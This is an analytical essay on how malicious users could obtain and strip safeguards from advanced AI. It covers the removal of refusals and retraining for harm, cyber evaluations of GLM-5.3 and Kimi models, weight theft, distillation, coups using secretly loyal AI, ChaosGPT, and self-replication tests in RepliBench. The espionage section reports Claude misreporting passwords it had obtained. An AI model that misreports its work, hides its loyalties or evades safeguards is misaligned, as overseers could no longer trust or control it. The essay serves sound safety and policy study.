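The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers withheld different subjects and had different standards for when an ability had returned. The figure for O'Brien and colleagues would also be lower if Rosati and colleagues are right about a faster way to relearn. But every measured figure for full recovery is below half of one percent.

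For a model that cost $300 million to train, 0.01% would be $30,000 and 0.4% would be $1.2 million. Many individuals could afford the first amount, and a criminal gang or a small state could afford the second. These figures assume that the percentages stay the same in much larger models. The evidence on that is mixed, and it comes from models that were nowhere near the frontier. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to recover from filtering alone, while the tokens needed to undo suppression grew roughly in line with the amount of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens to recover from filtering.

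The defenders would win the dispute if a developer built a restraint into a frontier-scale model and removing it took about as much compute as training the ability it blocks from scratch. Independent teams would have to attempt the removal, with good data, freedom to rewrite the weights, and permission to supply missing information when they use the model. If removal at that scale still took only a fraction of a percent of the compute needed to train from scratch, the pessimists would have a much stronger case than they can make from results on small models.

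Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before releasing it. Even if a model's restraints were very hard to remove, that might not protect people for long, since one group could remove them and publish the altered model.

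## What removing restraints adds to a system's abilities

Removing a model's refusals reveals latent capability but doesn't create any, so it probably adds little danger unless the model could already do harm. Further training, however, can teach a model something new. If a malicious user can remove the refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train, the danger therefore depends on the model's latent capability and whatever its new owner can afford to add.

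Anthropic offers the same model with and without some of its restraints. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Claude Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations may use it. The two share an underlying skill at hacking, but Fable 5's customers can use less of it.

Lifting an external restraint, such as a block on internet access, also lets a model do more with skills it already had. Capability restraints are the exception, because the user has to supply the missing ability. Careless removal can make a model less capable, as it did with some of the models that Hossain and colleagues altered.

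In practice, revealing an ability is hard to distinguish from adding one. Suppose a model completes a certain break-in once in every 100 attempts, and its owner trains it until it succeeds half the time. The training may have added an ability or only made an existing one reliable. The difference hardly matters to someone attacking computers, because they can usually see whether an attempt has worked and can run the original model again. In 100 independent attempts, that model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In biology, testing an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so a model that is right one time in 100 is almost useless, and training could add a great deal.

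### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its dangerous knowledge by its compliance with dangerous requests. The researchers measure knowledge by the model's score on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. When a model would refuse, the researchers use whichever of the four options it rates most likely. They measure compliance with a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests. The safety gap is the change in effective dangerous capabilities when someone removes the safeguards.

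Suppose a small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly, and complies with 10% of dangerous requests before its restraints are removed and 90% afterwards. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, a gap of 0.32. A larger model with the same compliance rates answers 80% correctly, so it goes from 0.08 to 0.72, a gap of 0.64. The gap doubles because the larger model answers twice as many questions correctly, although its refusals are as strong and as fragile as the small model's.

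Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, in models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened with model size, as one would expect if larger models know more and their refusals can be removed just as completely.

A wide gap doesn't by itself mean a dangerous model. If the developer of the larger model improved its refusals until it complied with only 2% of dangerous requests, the gap would grow to about 0.70, but the unrestrained model would still score 0.72. A model that never refused anything would have no gap. A malicious user cares only about the score after removal. The gap matters more to developers and regulators, because it shows how much they would underestimate a model by testing it with its safeguards on.

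The measure is also crude. A model that knows nothing can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. *Deep Ignorance* showed that always picking the longest answer works on 46% of the biology questions, so a model that complied with everything could score 0.46 on them without knowing any biology. And choosing the right option in a test is much easier than carrying out an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous.

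The 2025 paper found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models after removing the safeguards. A developer that tested only the restrained version of the larger model above would measure a score of 0.08 but release a model that can score 0.72 once its safeguards are removed.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tested an altered version of gpt-oss before publishing the model in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on practice contests in which players break into a computer to find a hidden piece of text.

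The attacker in this study is much better equipped than someone who downloads a model with the refusals already removed. OpenAI's own staff played the role, and they are skilled at training models and able to build suitable tasks. The study therefore covers both the abilities that removing restraints reveals and those a capable owner could add.

Even so, the altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially surpass the best of them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

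This is good evidence against the idea that removing a model's restraints and retraining it for harm gives its owner extraordinary new power. But it applies only to gpt-oss as of August 2025. Another model may start with much more latent capability, and the same effort would then produce a more capable system. The result may not keep holding for gpt-oss either, since nobody can recall the weights and a later attacker could train them with better data and methods.

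Comparing each new model with existing open models can also hide cumulative risk. Suppose every new open model is only 5% more dangerous than the last. Each developer could truthfully report that its release made little difference, but after ten releases the best open model would be 63% more dangerous than at the start. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision to publish, but someone also has to track the total increase across releases.

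### GLM-5.3

A year later, on 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced a much more capable model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as...* reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

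Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That limit would apply only on Z.ai's own service, unless the published model lacks those functions.

GLM-5.3 is also an example of added capability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from further training. That training included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments. The effect shows in an Anthropic test that required models to take full control of a program in 100 open-source projects. GLM-5.2 never succeeded, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the tasks. Someone who only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would still have a model that scored zero on this test.

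A malicious user with the right exercises and enough computing power could in principle train a model the same way. But Z.ai's results show what a large AI developer can add to a model's abilities, which is probably a good deal more than a person with rented computers can.

In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it came out. On 17 September it called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". The blogger Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that CAISI also placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure of cyber ability. Barry gives a slightly longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

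In its own evaluation, published on 29 September, Anthropic tried to have GLM-5.3 build complete attacks on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The test behind this comparison, ExploitBench, also appears in the results from Z.ai and CAISI, with very different scores:

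| Who reported the result | GLM-5.3 | Model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| CAISI | 61.1% | best American score, 100% |
| Anthropic | 12.2% (50 of 410) | Claude Mythos Preview, 13.7% (56 of 410) |

Vonk explains much of the difference. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic included every attempt and gave credit only for complete attacks. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a five-month-old model, while Z.ai chose the newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 can therefore be nearly level with one Anthropic model and well behind another.

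Because a malicious user can try repeatedly, the best of several attempts may be a more realistic measure than the success rate of a single attempt. A model that succeeds in 12% of attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, since a model that fails to exploit a flaw once may fail every time, but a user who needs only one way in can try other flaws.

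The model also did well in more realistic work. One of Anthropic's researchers had it attack a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 longer tasks, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the model never completed the other ten. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also be a nuisance to a malicious user.

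### What became of the safeguards

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two of the three techniques require a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so their failure against Claude reflects the effect of keeping its weights private more than the quality of its training.

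Anthropic also altered a copy of the weights to stop it from refusing requests. The original had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered copy refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. The work cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Compliance rose from under 10% to at least 88%, so by the logic of the safety gap, the model's effective dangerous capability rose about ninefold or more, although it had learned nothing new.

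Other people published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. Running one requires data-centre hardware because the model has 320 billion weights, but a user can rent that hardware.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to them. Vonk points out that Anthropic doesn't publish its own weights and that it ends its evaluation by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. OpenAI also competes with Z.ai. Three days after the announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had reasons to advertise high scores too. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between January and late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention.

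Anthropic's commercial interest casts more doubt on its presentation than on its main finding. CAISI and Irregular, which don't sell competing models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model they had tested for cyberattacks. Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable, since the model refused most harmful requests until somebody tampered with it. Those refusals may stop a casual user but not someone with $4,400 and some training in machine learning, so whether they count as a meaningful safeguard depends on whom they are supposed to stop.

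Defenders can use the same abilities. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models declined to help.

These results show that a malicious user could now start with a much more capable system than gpt-oss was a year earlier, at least in computer security. But the user gets roughly the model that Z.ai built, and other people can have it too. Nothing in the evaluations suggests that removing GLM-5.3's refusals made it better at hacking, planning or improving itself.

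### Restraints that fail late

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a restraint somebody can remove could be worse than having no restraint. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Refusing would be kinder, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

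A safety measure for AI may work like the chalk. It postpones the first serious failure, people build more powerful systems in the meantime, and the failure does more damage when it comes. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (The philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
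3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we add safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't add the safety measures. The argument requires only that late failures be worse than early ones on average. It doesn't apply to all safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead surgeons to build ever more dangerous scalpels. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle for people who find its conclusion absurd, and ask them which premise is false.

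Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. This is at least mathematically possible. If the chance of a failure is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total chance never exceeds 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure relies on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, which limits how reliable it can become. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be 63%. They add that near-perfect safety takes very precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage almost at random. Using AI to improve safety might help it keep pace with the danger, but then even a brief lapse could be disastrous.

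Others reject the second premise because people can reduce the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a similar policy of resilience. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs, unless the measures encourage people to build more powerful AI faster. They doubt that such measures could cope with the largest disasters, since the same fallible people would have to carry them out and nobody can undo a death. They also accept that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, make a fall both less likely and less harmful, and could be worth having even if the climber gets higher.

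Another reply is that the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. Suppose AI doubles in power every year, and a failure in year *t* kills 10,000 × 2^*t* people. Without a restraint, the first failure comes in year 2 and kills 40,000. With one, it comes in year 5 and kills 320,000. If the early failure frightens people into stopping, the restraint leads to 280,000 more deaths. If they carry on as before and a failure follows every year, 600,000 people die by the end of year 5 without the restraint, so the restraint saves 280,000 lives.

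Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be much larger. They accept this but reply that nobody can be so sure about AI, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent the larger ones, and restraints that make AI look safe might attract investment and bring the worst disaster sooner. The dispute then depends on how people would react to an early failure, which the argument can't establish.

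They also consider the reply that AI might do enough good before a catastrophe to make up for it. They call this a gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

The first step of the argument is more plausible for restraints on open-weight models than for AI in general, at least if removing a restraint counts as failure. People removed GLM-5.3's refusals within days. But if a restraint fails within days, nobody has time to build a much more powerful system while it holds, so the third premise looks weak. That premise would be stronger for a tamper-resistant defence that held for several years and then failed.

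Even a short-lived restraint can do harm if it leads a developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have kept private. OpenAI reduced this danger with gpt-oss by testing what the model could do after hostile retraining and considering the results before publishing it. Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening safeguards on GLM-5.3 that other people could remove. Those safeguards probably did some good by stopping casual misuse if Z.ai would have published the model anyway. But if it would have kept the weights private without the safeguards, they helped make the model available to everyone able to remove them.

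## How advanced a system a malicious user can get

Removing a model's refusals leaves it about as capable as before, so a malicious user's prospects depend mostly on which model they can get. The most capable models stay on their developers' computers. Almost anyone can download an older model and control it completely, or pay to use a newer one while its developer watches. Other routes offer a more advanced model, more control, or both, but few people can take them.

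| Route | Distance behind the newest models on sale | Control over the system |
|---|---|---|
| Download, run on rented data-centre hardware | about two to seven months | complete, unless the hardware's owner steps in |
| Download, run at home | up to a year or so | complete |
| Training an imitation | some way behind the model imitated | complete |
| Paying for a closed model | none | the developer can watch and cut off the user |
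| Stealing weights | none, or ahead if the model is unreleased | complete, but the thief must find hardware |
| Running the company or state that has the models | ahead | complete, with hardware to match |

### How far behind a download is

The most careful measurements concern computer security. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI estimated how far the open-weight models lagged by looking for closed models that did about equally well and counting the months between release dates.

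One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. A technical person who knew little about security could do 18 of them, and eight would normally take somebody with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

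The other tests checked whether a model could keep a long attack going in a simulated network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Across all the tests, the lag was four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

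AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A malicious user could work around a missing skill more easily than a general inability to carry out long plans. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

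The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A user could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, though that wouldn't help much if V4-Pro got stuck in the same place every time. A user who wants privacy can't rely on these prices, because they would need their own machines and have to pay for them even when idle.

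Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, which the best models managed for 20 flaws on average.

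By December, an open model had repeated the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made that spring. AISI had cautioned in July that this might not happen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model did about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same while the abilities available to everyone had risen.

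Moonshot had tried to prevent some of this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This kind of capability restraint worked fairly well for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. It may have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the model still hacked about as well as one of the best models from five months earlier. That fits the suspicion that developers can't remove much hacking ability from a model while keeping it good at programming.

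### Why the estimates differ

The gap is often smaller when measured across all abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The research group Epoch AI has its own index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the lags it has found since 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate comparisons for computer security and overall ability, and the security comparison agrees with AISI's.

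| Open-weight model | Ability | Lag at release | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short security tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | attacks on simulated networks | almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | overall | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | computer security | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | attacks on simulated networks | about 5 months | AISI |
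| Kimi K3.1 Pro | overall | 64 days | Raschka |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a published set of graduate-level science questions, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On a test that CAISI keeps private, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The science questions may be too easy to separate the two models. Developers can also train on published questions or similar material, which can make a model look better than it is.

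A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Raschka's index has the same bias, Kimi K3.1 Pro was really about four months behind at release. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access Chinese models through outside companies, some of which may run the models badly.

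A downloaded model also falls further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The downloader trails the leading developers' internal models by more than any of these figures.

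The system a malicious user can get is a poor starting point for world domination, because anyone with a subscription to a leading model can use a better one.

A delay of a few months matters much less to someone who only wants to do damage, because many potential targets take longer than that to update their defenses. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Better-equipped defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, and an older model could use the repairs to locate them.

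### Hardware, and models that others have altered

The best open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require about 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A user can rent data-centre machines, but the company that owns them can then investigate or disconnect the user. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. So a user who runs everything at home falls perhaps another six months behind.

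Altering the model is a smaller obstacle. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a slightly broader count of more than 6,500 in July. Hugging Face took down one that its makers had advertised for cyberattacks, but left many others up. The totals overstate the variety available, since anyone can upload another version of the same small model, but a malicious user needs only one good model.

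Some users won't need their own hardware. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that offers a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Customers can use it in a web browser, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, and the company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers. Because customers don't own the system, the company could close their accounts, and the police could ask it for records. That may not worry someone planning a single attack, but it would be a serious weakness in a plan to take over the world.

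### Imitating a better model

Open models might stay only months behind partly because their developers learn from closed ones. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and that model can learn only from the answers the stronger one returns.

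Buying the answers can be cheap. In a hypothetical example, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a developer $30,000 at $15 per million tokens. Getting that many answers without being noticed is harder. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

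*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official called it the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Developers everywhere distil models, usually their own. The practice isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

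The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the accusations with that model's poor results in hacking. The connection is plausible, because closed models refuse many requests to attack computers, or their filters block the answers, so an imitator would have fewer good examples to learn from. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. If the first explanation is right, restraints on closed models slightly hold back open ones too.

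A lone malicious user would gain little by distilling a model, because companies with thousands of times the money release distilled models for free. Distillation matters to the user mainly because it shortens the lag between the most advanced models and the best ones available for download. If American companies stopped it, or if US chip export rules slowed the Chinese developers, that lag might be a year instead of a few months.

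### Using someone else's system

A malicious user can pay for the newest model like anyone else and try to get past its restraints. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that did this. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

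Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

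Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. It then spent about ten days working out how far the campaign went, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the victims. Monitoring didn't prevent the first break-ins, but it ended the group's access to the model, leaving the group with only what it had already stolen.

A takeover would be much more exposed to this kind of interruption than espionage is, because a spy may need a model for only an afternoon. A system meant to gather money and machines for months would have to make a very large number of requests, all run on the developer's computers, and the user could lose access at any point. The user could open new accounts or go to another company, but couldn't retrain the model freely or keep a copy. If the system tried to improve itself, the improved version would also belong to the developer.

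Customers of this kind are therefore better placed to cause harm than to dominate. However, they could use the closed model for a few difficult jobs that look innocent and a downloaded model for the rest. The closed model's developer would then see only a small part of the activity.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model would get the newest system and could do anything with it in private. The standard analysis of this danger is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from RAND. It describes 38 ways to attack, from bribing an employee to breaking into the supply of hardware, and defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop:

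1. Amateurs, with about $1,000 and a few days to spend.
2. A capable professional who takes an opportunity, with up to $10,000 and several weeks.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders, comparable to ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months.
4. Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, comparable to 100 people with $10 million and a year.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people, $1 billion and years of preparation.

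Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach the fifth security level, and that doing so would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. Weights are hard to secure because a company has to keep them on thousands of machines that constantly answer customers' questions, and many employees need to work with them.

Because model files are large, a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If a model takes up a terabyte and those machines can send out only one megabyte a second without permission, copying it would take more than 11 days, and the company would have that long to notice. Anthropic described limits of this sort in May 2025, when it adopted stronger security for Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers outside governments, but explicitly excluded sophisticated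 state hackers and sophisticated insiders. That is roughly RAND's third level, without all of the protection against insiders. In the same year Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second level for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. These aims and recommendations don't establish what would happen if a capable state tried to steal a model.

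No theft of a frontier model's weights had become public by the end of 2025. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Both were leaks by people with legitimate access, and neither model was the best in the world. The absence of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the company might never find out.

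Most of the people Bengio or Hendrycks worry about probably couldn't steal a model. An angry loner can't run a fourth-level operation. A government that can is already powerful, and would usually want the model for its own intelligence services and military. People who couldn't steal a model themselves could still get a copy if an employee sold it or gave it away.

### People who already have the newest models

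Some malicious users wouldn't have to steal an advanced system. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or a single person, seize power even in an established democracy. They are concerned with heads of state, military leaders, and the heads and senior staff of AI companies, who have the newest models and enormous amounts of computing power. Any other malicious user would start the last two steps to dominance, growing and outrunning everyone else, at a disadvantage.

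Safety restraints would hardly hinder malicious insiders at an AI company. Developers already give testers and vetted customers less restrained versions of their models, so a chief executive could ask for one without having to tamper with anything.

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government has to find soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. The argument is that AI could weaken this check in three ways:

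- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone.
- Somebody who builds AI systems could make them secretly loyal. The systems would pass every test, go to work in the armed forces, and obey their hidden master when the time came.
- A few people could have exclusive use of systems with superhuman skill in designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use them to gain power until a coup was possible.

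The second way is the most worrying for anyone who thinks only of outsiders, because whoever corrupts one system could also corrupt its successors. If AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, each generation might pass a secret loyalty to the next without any human engineer knowing.

There are good objections to this. Today's armies consist of people, and a company with a superb model has no troops. Until armed forces hand a large share of their weapons over to AI, a plotter still needs human supporters. Armed forces also buy equipment slowly and test it for years, so others would have time to object. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that is more capable than people in every area, and they agree that the danger grows as AI replaces people.

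Competition also limits how far ahead of others a malicious user's system could be. If the best open model is about three months behind the best closed model on sale, and several companies are close together at the top, nobody has exclusive use of an ability for very long. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best systems to itself and used them to build better ones could get much further ahead than published comparisons show. It would need a great deal of hardware and electricity, though, which are hard to hide from a government, and the government could send in the police.

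That leaves the government itself as the more dangerous case. A head of state already commands the police and the army, and mainly lacks certainty that people will follow an illegal order. AI that follows such orders would provide that certainty. Davidson and colleagues would argue against relying on the old remedies for this problem, such as courts and a free press, because they work partly through officials' ability to refuse to cooperate, and AI would remove that check.

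They recommend rules against such uses, inspections for secret loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the most advanced systems. Sharing access conflicts with the advice on theft. The easiest way to protect weights from thieves is to let very few people near them, but that also makes it easier for one of those people to misuse the model unnoticed. A company could ease the conflict by letting other parties use and inspect a system without giving them its weights. It would then have to persuade them that the system they inspected was the one its leaders were using.

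## Whether an unrestrained system could grow

A malicious user without a government or an AI company behind them starts with a few machines, and can hope for dominance only if the system grows. Growth here means more copies of the system, more money, more computing power and better software. These reinforce each other, because copies can earn money and use it to rent computers that run more copies, some of which can work on the software. It is unclear how far this could go, even if the system kept obeying its user.

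### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of an AI agent whose goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the agent as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task step by step. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

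The agent accomplished little. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet fads, it researched nuclear weapons, failed to recruit other AI tools and sent some tweets. Even a more capable agent couldn't have grown much, because GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's computers. The agent couldn't copy or retrain the model's weights, and OpenAI could have cut it off at any time.

A malicious user today can get a model's weights, and agents are far more capable than they used to be. In recent experiments, agents have broken into other computers, installed working copies of a model there, and organised hundreds of other agents to work on one project.

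### Copies

A user who has the weights can copy the model by hand and needs only another machine to run it on. Self-replication, in which the system finds a machine and sets up the copy without help, matters if the user can't keep up with the copying, if the police arrest the user, or if the machines belong to somebody else.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover obtaining money and computers, stealing a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine and keeping it running there. The best of the five models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies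 that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but might soon become one with some improvement or human help.

A malicious user can pass an identity check, open a bank account and restart a copy that has crashed. The tests are therefore better evidence about an AI that has escaped and has no human help than about one whose owner wants it to spread.

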